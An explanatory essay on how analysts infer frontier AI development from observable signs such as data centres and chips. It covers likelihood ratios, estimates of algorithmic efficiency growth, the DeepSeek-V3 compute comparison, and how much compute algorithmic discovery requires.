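# Observable signs of frontier AI development when capability depends on algorithms more than on hardware

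## What makes a sign of AI development informative, and why analysts watched hardware

Frontier AI development means building artificial-intelligence models that match or exceed the best that exist at the time. A model that was at the frontier two years ago may be ordinary today. Few organisations do this work. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) puts the number in the tens. Most are private companies with good commercial reasons to keep their methods and unfinished models secret.

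Governments and independent researchers want to know how advanced each developer is, preferably before it makes an announcement, but they usually have no right to inspect its work. Until late 2023, according to Sastry and colleagues, even the US government typically learned of a new advanced model only after its developer had announced it. Anyone who wants to know sooner has to make inferences about the model from things they can observe, such as a building site or a burst of hiring. Analysts have relied most on hardware because of how developers make a model.

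### How a model comes into being

Most current AI models are artificial neural networks. A network's weights, a very large set of adjustable numbers, determine how it turns an input, such as a question or an image, into an output. The weights start out random. During training, a computer gives the network a piece of data, such as a passage with the next word withheld, compares the network's prediction with the right answer, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this over vast amounts of text, much of it from the internet. Developers then refine the model with more specialised training, for instance on human ratings of its answers.

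A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimals. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. The forum post *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* mentions that the European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" at around 10²⁵ FLOP, a 1 followed by 25 zeros.

AI chips are processors that carry out enormous numbers of these operations in parallel. A cluster is a group of these chips working as a single system, and its speed is measured in operations per second. Training compute is that speed multiplied by the training time. A cluster that sustains 10¹⁹ operations per second performs 10²⁵ operations in a million seconds, or just under twelve days. A cluster a tenth as fast takes about four months. The size of a cluster therefore determines the pace of training, but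 an analyst also needs to know how long training lasted to work out the total compute.

Data centres are the industrial buildings that house the chips and their networking, power supply and cooling. Sastry and colleagues calculate that 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage or cooling.

Chips also run models after training, which is called inference, as when a chatbot answers a question. One answer takes very little computing compared with a training run, but there are a great many answers, and Amazon's cloud division once estimated that inference made up 90% of its workload. Researchers also use the same chips for experiments that test whether an idea works. Someone looking at a data center from outside can't tell which of these jobs its chips are doing.

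### Where signs can arise

AI development starts with chips, electricity, people and data. Researchers use some of these inputs to find better methods. The developer then does a training run to produce the finished model, which it may sell or keep for in-house use. The last stage is the model's effects in the world.

Each stage of AI development leaves different traces. Companies that buy chips or power leave records with suppliers, utilities and local authorities. Research may produce papers, or at least job advertisements. Outside the building, a training run shows up as little more than electricity use and heat. Once a finished model is on sale, anyone can test it. Its effects appear later still, in markets and accident reports.

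Signs near the start of this chain appear early but are only loosely related to what a model will be able to do. The relation becomes more direct toward the end of the chain, but by then the capability already exists. Better algorithms come from the research stage, and developing them doesn't require planning applications that analysts could observe.

### Indicators and likelihood ratios

Analysts of military surprise have studied this kind of inference the longest. Their field, warning intelligence (also known as indications intelligence), tries to foresee hostile action. *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002) dates the field to the early Cold War. The field's basic concepts apply well to AI development.

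An indicator is an observable fact that is more likely if a given AI development is under way than if it is not. The likelihood ratio measures how much more likely: it is the probability of the sign if the development exists, divided by the probability of the sign if it doesn't. Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, gives the rule that CIA analysts tried out for updating on new evidence:

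revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

His example is a foreign army that moves troops to a border. If an analyst thinks the move is twice as likely before a war as without one, the ratio is 2/1 and the analyst should double the odds of war. If the ratio is 1/1, the odds don't change, even if the news is dramatic.

A new data centre can be weak evidence of secret AI development, as an example with made-up numbers shows. An analyst thinks there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that a company is secretly training a model beyond anything on the market. She then learns that it is building a huge new facility. The chance that it would build one is 0.9 if it is training such a model and 0.8 if it isn't, because paying customers need chips too. The likelihood ratio is 1.125, which raises her estimate from 20% to only 22%. A leaked training log would be much stronger evidence, though most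 of the time none will surface. If one would surface in 30% of cases where the model existed and in 1% of cases where it didn't (through a forgery or a misreading), the ratio would be 30, and her estimate would rise from 20% to 88%.

*Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter in Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (CIA, 1999), makes the same point using the example of a fever. A high temperature is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence of which illness they have, because many illnesses cause fever. Similarly, a large data centre shows that a company is serious about AI, but not whether the company is using it to train models, run experiments or answer customers' questions.

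Three complications from Zlotnick matter a good deal for AI.

- **Context can drain a sign of its value.** Suppose a big power has already threatened its small neighbour for months. By the time troops move, the only live alternative to invasion is extreme pressure short of invasion, and troop movements fit that nearly as well. The ratio sinks towards 1/1 just when the news looks most alarming. Likewise, once everyone knows that a company is expanding as fast as it can to serve demand, its next data centre adds almost nothing.
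- **Signs are often not independent.** An analyst may multiply likelihood ratios together only if each sign would be equally likely whether or not the others had appeared, given the hypothesis. A chip order, a grid connection and a building permit usually reflect a single decision to build. Counting them as three pieces of evidence inflates the result.
- **Evidence ages.** A government's assurance in January is weaker evidence about its policy in February. With AI the decay has a particular cause: if better methods lower the hardware that a given capability needs, last year's estimate of what a cluster could produce is out of date even though nobody has touched the cluster.

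### Lead time

A sign can be close to conclusive and still useless as a warning. A model's release, for example, leaves no doubt that the model exists, but it provides no lead time, which is the interval between when a sign becomes visible and when the capability exists.

Grabo, in *Strategic Warning*, argues from decades of experience that evidence often gets worse as an attack approaches. Large deployments and supply movements start weeks or months before an attack, and an army can almost never hide them entirely. The last steps, which are staff conferences, issuing ammunition and a final order, need little visible activity. In 1945 Japanese intelligence watched Soviet forces build up in the Far East for some seven months, concluded correctly that they would be ready to attack at any time after 1 August, and still had no immediate warning when the attack came on the night of 8–9 August.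 Even a correct date may change. In a study she cites, about 44% of 162 planned attack dates were delayed.

Building a data centre is like deploying an army, in that it takes long enough and involves enough outsiders for people to notice. Starting a training run or trying out a new algorithm on chips already in place is more like giving the final order to attack. The parallel is limited because a data centre has many possible uses, while an army massed at a border has few other reasons to be there. Still, it suggests that hardware can at best indicate a date after which something becomes possible. Analysts who announce more than that can lose credibility when the event doesn't happen. Hitler is said to have postponed his western offensive 29 times, and although the Dutch had a source in Berlin who correctly reported nearly every date, they ignored the warning that turned out to be real.

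### The case for hardware

Analysts settled on hardware, despite how ambiguous a data centre is, largely because the alternatives were worse. Sastry and colleagues rated computing power (or "compute"), the other ingredients of AI and the trained model itself on four properties. The ratings are their judgements, not measurements.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
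| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

A sign's detectability matters most to an observer. A frontier cluster needs thousands of chips, a large building, cooling, and roughly as much power as a town. Obtaining permits and power involves outside parties. In 2023, only around 140 data centres worldwide were above 100 megawatts, few enough for a small team to review.

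Excludability means that whoever holds the chips can stop others from using them, if necessary by unplugging them. Nobody can do that with an idea, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Excludability matters mainly to regulators, but it also helps observers, because a company that needs chips must buy or rent them from a supplier, who then knows about the transaction.

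Hardware is easier to quantify than talent. Analysts can count chips, and each type has a published speed, so they can turn a chip count into a rough ceiling on training compute. Talent has no comparable unit. Citation counts, for example, favour older researchers and vary by field.

Finally, a few firms dominate the supply chain. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia held over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactured most of the world's advanced AI chips, and TSMC depended on lithography machines that only ASML could make. An analyst who can estimate these firms' output can estimate the world total and use it to check what individual developers seem to own.

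They also acknowledge that finding a data centre does not identify the models inside it. Identifying the models would require the owner to monitor and report what the machines are doing.

### The premise underneath

These properties make hardware worth watching only if developers need a great deal of compute to reach the frontier. In 2024, there was strong support for the view that they did. The compute behind notable AI systems had doubled roughly every six months since 2010, a 350-million-fold rise over thirteen years. Chip performance for a given price had doubled only every two years or a little longer, so developers were mostly buying more chips. They had reason to do so because research on scaling laws had found that a model's basic error falls smoothly and predictably as its compute, data and size grow.

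If every frontier model needs a giant cluster, a developer without access to one has no frontier model. Access to a cluster is only weak evidence that a developer has such a model, as the likelihood ratio of 1.125 showed. Watching hardware is therefore much better for ruling developers out than for establishing what the remaining ones have achieved, and it stops being a reliable way to rule them out if the premise weakens.

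People who favour watching hardware recognise that it may become less informative. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, consider whether rival states could see enough of one another's AI projects to deter each other. They judge that visibility is probably high while frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but that this could change. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) states that chips and data centres are the only input with a notable physical footprint, and that AI research needs relatively few chips. Researchers developed the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with about as much data and compute as had been available before, as Sastry and colleagues note in a footnote. Counting chips at the time would have given an analyst no sign of that advance.

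### Three kinds of observer

Whether a sign is visible depends on who is looking, and it helps to keep three positions apart.

Outside analysts can use only information that is public or for sale. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes a team at the non-profit research institute Epoch AI that searches satellite images, building permits and local legal documents to map American data centres with their costs, power and owners. The research firm SemiAnalysis sells information of this kind in its data-centre model, at a price many people cannot afford. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) lists regulatory filings, procurement databases, executives' statements and job postings as open sources on how institutions use AI, but notes that some of the most diagnostic indicators require privileged access.

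Intelligence services can try to uncover what a developer wants to hide by recruiting insiders and intercepting communications. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) counts spies, unintentional leaks and whistleblowers among the human sources that could raise confidence that no secret project exists. These sources matter more for algorithms than for buildings, since an employee can describe a method, which a photograph would not show. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), on finding hidden data centres, says that what agencies achieve by combining all their methods is hard to estimate from public information, so any claim about what they can see of AI developers' work should carry a wide margin of error.

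A reviewer with inside access (an inspector, an auditor, or an evaluator admitted by the company) can ask what a particular set of chips was running on a given day and check the answer against the logs. This resolves the ambiguity about what a data centre is being used for. But reviewers can see only the sites and records opened to them, which don't include undeclared clusters. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore pairs inspections with satellite images and open-source reports, which can help inspectors decide which suspect site to visit.

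## What it means for capability to depend on algorithms

Better algorithms can weaken the link between chips and capability in three different ways, and people who write about "algorithmic progress" don't always say which they mean.

Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. Suppose a company trains a record-breaking model on 30,000 chips, and two years later a rival trains an equally good one on 1,000. Observers probably noticed the larger cluster, but a cluster of 1,000 chips could belong to a university or a bank, so observers may no longer know how many developers have the capability or who they are.

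Frontier progress, meaning an advance in the best capability of any model, can also come from algorithms alone. A leading company then uses the chips it already owns to produce a better model than anyone has had before. The company and its data centres are well known, but the buildings don't change, so an outside analyst has no reason to think that anything has happened.

In the extreme case, capability hardly depends on hardware at all. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives the example of a single consumer graphics card being enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, and thinks that governing AI through compute would probably be infeasible by then. Observers could no longer even list the possible developers, because millions of people own such a card. Ordinary efficiency gains might lead there if they went on for long enough. So might a new kind of AI that needs far less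 compute, though Barnett calls this possibility speculative. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026, predicts such a successor, while arguing that today's language models have become more efficient much more slowly than most people believe. A slow measured trend therefore doesn't rule out hardware independence, which could arrive suddenly.

### Effective compute

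Effective compute puts hardware and algorithms on one scale. It is physical training compute multiplied by an efficiency factor:

effective compute = A × C

C is the training compute, and A measures how much better current methods and data are than those of a chosen base year, when A = 1. If researchers learn to train the same model with a third of the compute, A rises from 1 to 3, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP is equivalent to a base-year run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

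Now let A grow by a factor g every year. A capability that took C(0) at the start will, after t years, take

C(t) = C(0) / gᵗ

The requirement halves about every seven and a half months at g = 3, slightly less than every five months at g = 6, and every three months at g = 16. This decline is catch-up progress. A developer can instead make frontier progress by keeping C the same and applying the better methods to it, which increases effective compute g-fold a year and produces a stronger model.

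One value of g describes both only if an improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every scale and works beyond the current frontier as well as behind it, and neither condition is certain. A survey of the estimates in Epoch AI's newsletter gives distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) as a case where the definition breaks down. Distillation can bring a small model close to its teacher's level with very little compute, but it doesn't let anyone use the same compute to go past the best teacher available.

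### How researchers estimate g

Estimating algorithmic progress requires the training compute, release date and some measure of the capability of each model in a set. The simplest method is to pick a test score, find the model that reaches it with the least training compute at each date, and see how fast that amount falls.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) measured how far the compute needed for a fixed score fell, as part of a study of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The score was a low one, 15% after correction for guessing, on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Among ten major developers, the compute needed to reach it fell 50-fold. The first model passed that score in January 2023, so the fall took at most 26 months, and g, the factor by which the required compute falls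 each year, was at least 6. When small developers were also included, the fall was close to 8,000-fold, and on the same dates g would be above 60, about ten times as high.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) instead fits one equation to all the models at once. Using more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023, it finds that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. The often-quoted figure of "3 times a year" for algorithmic progress comes from this estimate. The figure is now historical, because it covers only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, and its data end before developers began training models to reason at length before answering. A later calculation on updated data, reported in Epoch AI's survey, widened the interval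 to between 1.5 and 64 times a year.

Tests have a short life, because models soon score close to full marks and the test can no longer tell them apart. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by combining 1,324 results, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single capability score. They then assumed that

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

where k is what extra compute buys and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To separate the two, they looked at models of different sizes that a developer had built with the same recipe. Since b is the same for all of these, any difference in score must come from compute, and that gives k. Only three families had enough data, all of them generations of Meta's Llama, and their average k was 0.168. With k in hand, they worked out b for the frontier models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year.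 The efficiency gain is the factor by which a developer would have had to increase compute to get the same rise in score:

g = e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

Small errors in k cause large errors in g because k is in an exponent. Llama 2 alone gives a g of 4, and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20. Including the error margins for each family widens the range to between 1 (no progress) and 50.

Estimates that follow the cheapest model at each capability level, and so measure catch-up directly, tend to be higher. Epoch AI's survey lists one from 2025 with a median of 16-fold a year, and Barnett puts the range across the literature at 3-fold to 60-fold. Part of the gap reflects a real difference in what the estimates measure, because a developer who is catching up can distil from existing models and copy published methods, and already knows that the target is reachable. The higher figures also include some of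 the gains from post-training, the refinement that follows pre-training.

The survey's best guess is about 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a more cautious estimate of 2 to 6. The rate is still unsettled. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, needed a rate of efficiency progress to forecast whether AI research could become self-accelerating, and found that published estimates differed by an order of magnitude, more than for any other input.

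### Reasons to distrust the numbers

There is so little data that one unusual pair of models can determine the result. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4. The two performed about equally well, according to Epoch AI, but GPT-5 used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, training would become 5¹², or about 244 million, times more efficient. That figure is clearly implausible, but smaller distortions from release timing are harder to spot.

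Some developers have better methods than others at any given date, but the equations also tend to assume that all are equally good. Among smaller models, Mertens and colleagues found some developers up to 61 times as efficient as others. Even within one company, after allowing for release date, models near the top of the range were 41 times as efficient with compute as those near the bottom. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that assuming equal methods could make the 2024 study's growth rate as much as nine times too high.

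**Distillation** raises a different problem, because the usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train the teacher model. DistilBERT, an early example cited in Epoch AI's survey, kept 97% of its teacher's capability with 3% of the teacher's training compute. On paper that is a gain of more than thirtyfold, but only for someone who has the teacher or can get its outputs. The 2025 study by Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models for this reason. That choice makes sense for judging whether a company could pull ahead on its present chips, but an estimate of how soon a small group could copy an existing capability should count distillation, since the group will certainly use it.

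**Some gains appear only at large scale**, which is the most serious challenge to the formula. The 2024 estimate implies that algorithms became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the improvements behind that figure by training small language models with and without various modern components. The changes they tested together raised efficiency by less than a factor of ten, and they estimated that others in the literature would add less than another factor of ten.

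They then compared the Transformer with its predecessor, the LSTM, at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. They extrapolate that at 2023 budgets, around 10²² FLOP, even an early Transformer would have a 352-fold advantage. The move to Transformers, plus a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and data, accounts for 88% of the total gain they could reconstruct (measured on a logarithmic scale).

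Measured algorithmic progress can rise even when no one invents a new algorithm. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a hypothetical field that adopts the Transformer in 2018 and then only buys more chips. The standard method would show its algorithms improving every year, because larger runs would benefit more from the same invention. Gundlach and colleagues make a similar point with a real design. Measured against an LSTM, a modern variant of the Transformer appears to improve by 63% a year as developers scale it up. Measured against an ordinary Transformer, the same models show no yearly improvement.

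Their evidence has a large gap in it. The biggest model they trained had 29 million adjustable numbers, tiny by current standards, and they had to extrapolate across several orders of magnitude to reach the budgets of 2023. The two big changes still made up most of the gain when they varied the key slope by 25% either way. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports a similar pattern from separate tests: three improvements that work at any size saved a combined factor of 3.5 on a small model, whereas the Transformer is worth 10 to 50 at large scale. (Whether researchers also need large clusters to discover such things is a separate question.)

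If this is right, g differs between developers. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a very small run, Gundlach and colleagues think the gain from algorithms over a decade may have been only about 20-fold. Small groups would then catch up more slowly than expected from the headline rates, and hardware independence would be further off. A company with a giant cluster would gain the most from algorithms, and an outsider couldn't detect that gain by looking at the cluster.

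**Much of the progress may be in data.** Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that the term "algorithmic progress" is misleading for this reason. Patel and Han (2026) tested the idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* by training small models with different combinations of published recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together they reduced it by a factor of about 15 over the six years, or 1.57 per year. Multiplying separately measured savings therefore overstates the total, since 12.0 × 3.7 is about 44. Patel and Han expect their rate to be too low for frontier models, because such small runs miss gains that require scale and because they didn't test AI-generated data or data from paid experts.

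For developers trying to catch up, it makes little difference whether a model is cheaper because of better algorithms or cleaner training data, but the distinction may matter for detection. Developers buy some of their data from outside firms, and those purchases leave commercial records that a new algorithm does not.

### How much of the frontier's advance comes from algorithms

Most of the evidence so far concerns catching up to the frontier. Studies of the frontier itself disagree. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance there to training compute. By their figures, the compute used to train the top model grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, far more than efficiency improved. If they are right, a company that stopped adding chips would soon fall behind, and monitoring hardware would still be a fairly good way to track the leaders.

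By contrast, the 2025 study by Ho and colleagues estimates that algorithms account for more than half of frontier progress. Their frontier score rose by 0.55 a year, and they calculate that algorithms alone would have added about 0.3 with compute held constant. The two studies differ partly because they cover different periods. The data in Mertens and colleagues' study stop in March 2025, and the last model to top their ranking is GPT-4.5, which did so because of its size. In Ho and colleagues' study, every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Epoch AI's survey also reports that capabilities had kept improving over the preceding year without much growth in training compute.

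These later gains still depended partly on hardware. Reasoning models use more inference compute because they generate a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. An analyst who looks only at training compute will attribute the whole improvement to algorithms, when some of it came from the extra inference compute.

### When developers stop publishing compute

All of these methods require knowing how much compute went into each model, which developers don't disclose for many leading models. These gaps can bias g in either direction. Suppose the first model to reach a certain score used compute efficiently, but the amount is secret. The record then starts with a less efficient model, so the compute requirement appears to fall further than it did, and g comes out too high. If the secret, efficient model is instead the most recent one, the record misses the latest drop and g comes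 out too low.

An analyst can try to estimate the missing figure from other evidence, but inferring it from the model's score would be circular because that inference already assumes a value for g. The figure is hardest to estimate for post-training. According to Epoch AI, there is too little public information about post-training compute to work out any trend, even though much of the recent improvement came from post-training.

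Scores and release dates are still available, and they can at least show that progress has sped up. Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the pace of progress and found that they could usually detect it from their combined score within two or three months. In simulations with no change, the method raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. Even if it caught every real acceleration, an alarm would be only about 2.6 times as likely when progress had sped up as when it had not. In real data, they found that progress had become 1.95 times as fast from about April 2024. Without compute figures, nobody could tell whether chips or algorithms caused the speedup.

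### A falling requirement, worked through

The formula can be applied to the H100, a chip that can perform about 989 trillion operations a second in a number format commonly used for training. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data, so this example assumes they achieve 40% of that rate. One H100 then performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days, so a 90-day training run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 32,500 H100s. The table gives the number of H100s that would reach the same capability in later years.

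| Yearly efficiency gain (g) | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32,500 | 10,800 | 3,600 | 1,200 |
| 6 | 32,500 | 5,400 | 900 | 150 |
| 16 | 32,500 | 2,000 | 130 | 8 |

At the power draw that Sastry and colleagues give, 32,500 chips need around 40 megawatts. Three years later, an observer should be looking for a modest data centre with 1,200 chips drawing about 1.5 megawatts if g = 3, or a single server with eight chips if g = 16. The number of chips needed falls tenfold in about two years at g = 3 and in about ten months at g = 16.

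Some of the table's assumptions favor the small developer. The table assumes that g stays constant for three years and is the same for small and huge runs, which Gundlach and colleagues dispute. It also assumes that the developer has the best methods and data of the day. For the bottom row, that probably includes the outputs of a stronger model, since the figure of 16 comes from a catch-up estimate. The table counts only the final training run, not experiments or failed attempts. However, a developer that let the run take a year would need only a quarter as many chips.

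The frontier also advances in the meantime. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest training run would grow from 10²⁶ to more than 10²⁸ FLOP in three years, before any gain in efficiency. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) combines better chips, higher spending and better algorithms into a conservative estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year, or a thousandfold in three years. The owner of those 1,200 chips would therefore have a model that the leaders had long since surpassed. That model would hardly matter in a race for the best one, but it would matter a great deal if it had a capability that is dangerous in itself, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, because the existence of better models doesn't reduce that danger.

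### DeepSeek-V3

The best-known real case is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. Josephson compares the 2.788 million chip-hours its final training run took on Nvidia H800s with the roughly 30.84 million on H100s for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released five months earlier. DeepSeek used about one eleventh as many chip-hours, and the H800 is a slightly weaker version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with US export rules.

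That is a big difference for an observer. A cluster of 2,000 chips completes 2.788 million chip-hours in 58 days, while finishing Meta's run in the same time would take about 22,000 chips.

Josephson credits the saving to several techniques. One was a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network processes each piece of text. Another was doing some of the arithmetic at lower precision, which saves chip-hours by letting a chip perform more operations an hour. Because lower precision doesn't reduce the number of operations, the ratio of eleven is not an exact ratio of training compute.

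The figure covers only the final run, so it leaves out the experiments that led to the design, any runs DeepSeek abandoned, and the training of any other model whose outputs went into the training data. Someone who started with 2,000 chips and none of that earlier work could not have expected the same result. An observer also could not have used the figure to work out how many chips DeepSeek owned.

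It is also a poor basis for estimating g. If the two models were equally capable, an elevenfold saving in five months would be more than 300-fold a year. But Meta had used a conventional design in which the whole network processes every piece of text, which made Llama a compute-intensive baseline. Much of the gap therefore reflects differences between two developers rather than five months of progress.

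DeepSeek-V3 is an example of catch-up progress. It came close to existing models with far less hardware, but did not advance the frontier. DeepSeek also still depended heavily on hardware. It needed the equivalent of 2,000 data-centre chips running for two months, and according to Josephson, the techniques that helped it most work best at large scale.

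## Whether better algorithms need hardware to discover

Finding a better algorithm may take a lot of computing, in which case a company that leads through algorithms would still leave a hardware trace. The argument is that researchers find useful algorithms by experiment, because theory rarely predicts what will work, and that the decisive experiments are large and grow along with frontier models. If so, a leader needs many chips, and an observer can conclude that a developer without them is not the leader.

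OpenAI's spending seems to support this. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, basic research and generating training data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites similar ratios for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of openly documented research models.

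But these figures only measure what companies chose to spend. A company with $5 billion of computing will find uses for it, and might have made the same discoveries with much less.

### What published discoveries cost

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tried to measure directly how much compute it takes to develop better algorithms. He listed 36 pre-training methods used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, whose developers had described their training in detail. For each method, he estimated the total FLOP used to train all the models in the paper that introduced it, and the combined speed of the chips the researchers used.

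The Transformer needed little compute. All the models in the original paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the researchers trained them on a single machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. One H100 running at 40% of its top speed could do the same work in about 28 hours.

Nine of the 36 methods took a negligible number of operations to develop. Some methods perform the same calculation faster, so researchers don't have to train a whole model to check that the answers are still good. Developing these methods can still require many chips. ZeRO, which spreads training across many processors, used hardware about as fast as 50 H100s, though only briefly.

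Among the methods that did take substantial compute, the amount grew 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), and the speed of the hardware grew 2.14-fold. Chip performance per dollar improved by only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more on computing.

Barnett then asked how many of the methods researchers could have developed under a legal limit on compute. A limit equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have excluded only about half of them, and so would a limit of eight H100s. He concludes that such limits alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The result is also discouraging for anyone trying to monitor AI development, since eight H100s fit in one server.

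If the trends continue, the median method in 2028 will need around 1,000 H100s. Excluding methods with negligible FLOP, the median will be 10²⁴ operations, which would take those chips about a month. At the power draw that Sastry and colleagues give, the chips would use about 1.25 megawatts. That would require a data centre, but not a conspicuous one, particularly since Epoch AI thinks most of the world's AI compute probably isn't used for frontier AI.

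Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments, earlier work that a paper built on, later tests of whether a method still worked on bigger models, and whatever the leading companies have kept secret. They therefore understate the compute that discovery took. But researchers with fewer chips would have used them more carefully, so the totals aren't the minimum needed either. A bigger problem is that Barnett counts every method equally, and half of the methods may account for much less than half of the progress.

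### Ideas that look poor on small models

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025) sorts innovations by how their value changes with scale. Compute-independent innovations help about as much on a small training run as on a large one. Compute-dependent innovations help on large runs but do little on small ones, where they can even make the model worse. The paper measures the benefit as a compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute the old method needs to reach a given performance divided by the compute the new one needs.

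| Innovation | What it does | Compute-equivalent gain | Compute-dependent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Replaces the earlier network design | 20–50 | Yes |
| Mixture of experts | Uses only part of the network for each piece of text | 7–11 | Yes |
| Sparse attention | Compares each word with only some of the earlier ones | 4.8–7 | Yes |
| Rotary position embedding | Represents the order of words better | 1.7 | No |
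| Layer normalisation | Keeps values inside the network in a steady range | 1.67 | No |
| FlashAttention | Reorganises a calculation to suit the chip's memory | 1 (but 2–4 times faster) | No |

The large gains are all compute-dependent. These are rough estimates from papers that used different tests, and the figure of 11 for mixture of experts comes only from the confounded DeepSeek–Llama comparison.

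Sanderson and colleagues also ran their own tests, on one model with about 50 million parameters and another with about 110 million. Sparse attention needed roughly twice as much compute as the ordinary method on the smaller model, but nearly matched it on the larger one. Anyone who had tested it only on the smaller model would have dropped it. The gain from the compute-independent methods also varied with model size, despite their name. The combined gain of about 3.5 that Josephson reported came from the smaller model, and the gain on the larger one was only 1.80. Two model sizes, both tiny, are weak evidence for either trend.

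Gundlach and colleagues suggest that researchers may not recognise an innovation that looks modest on a small model until they have used a lot of compute. Some algorithms might even harm every model that a small group can train and help only very large ones.

In 2020, a team led by Jared Kaplan estimated how developers should divide a compute budget between a bigger model and more data. Their advice favoured bigger models too strongly, partly because the models they tested were small. Within the range they tested, the mistake wasted almost no compute. But Gundlach and colleagues estimate that by 2023, a developer still following the advice would have needed 3.7 times as much compute as one following the corrected rule of 2022.

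However, an idea that works best at scale may still be discoverable on a small machine. Sanderson and colleagues say that their labels describe the scale at which an innovation helps, and that researchers often first identify compute-dependent innovations in small experiments. Josephson, a co-author, goes further in his newsletter article, claiming that the largest advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. The Transformer fits that claim poorly. The lower estimate of its gain, 20-fold, comes from the original paper, in which a model trained with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP beat a rival that had used 7.7 × 10¹⁹. The advantage was already obvious on eight chips, although nobody could yet see how much it would grow.

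Josephson also reports Tom Davidson's objection that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though fewer organisations can afford frontier-scale runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now means dozens or hundreds of H100s. He may well be right, but this doesn't help an outside analyst much, because a few hundred H100s draw less than half a megawatt, and a university or medium-sized company could run that many, though a hobbyist could not.

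### Whether experiments must keep growing

Even if a few hundred chips are enough today, experiments may have to grow along with frontier models. The 2.5-fold yearly growth that Barnett found is well below the roughly fivefold growth in frontier training compute, so published experiments have been shrinking relative to the frontier. This might mean that small experiments are still informative, or only that researchers who publish have smaller budgets than those who don't.

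Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily a company can make up for a shortage of compute with more researchers. If σ is above 1, researchers and compute are substitutes, and a big enough research staff can keep making progress with a fixed number of chips. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed number of chips eventually limits progress no matter how many researchers the company has.

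Suppose the standard formula gives equal weight to chips and researchers, and a company keeps its chips constant while employing a hundred times as many researchers. Its total research effort rises about 30-fold if σ = 2, but only about twofold if σ = 0.5. With σ = 0.5, the company could never more than double its research effort by hiring alone.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that can easily swap one for the other should buy more compute per employee. They therefore fitted

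ln(research compute / staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

and got σ = 2.58, which makes researchers and compute strong substitutes.

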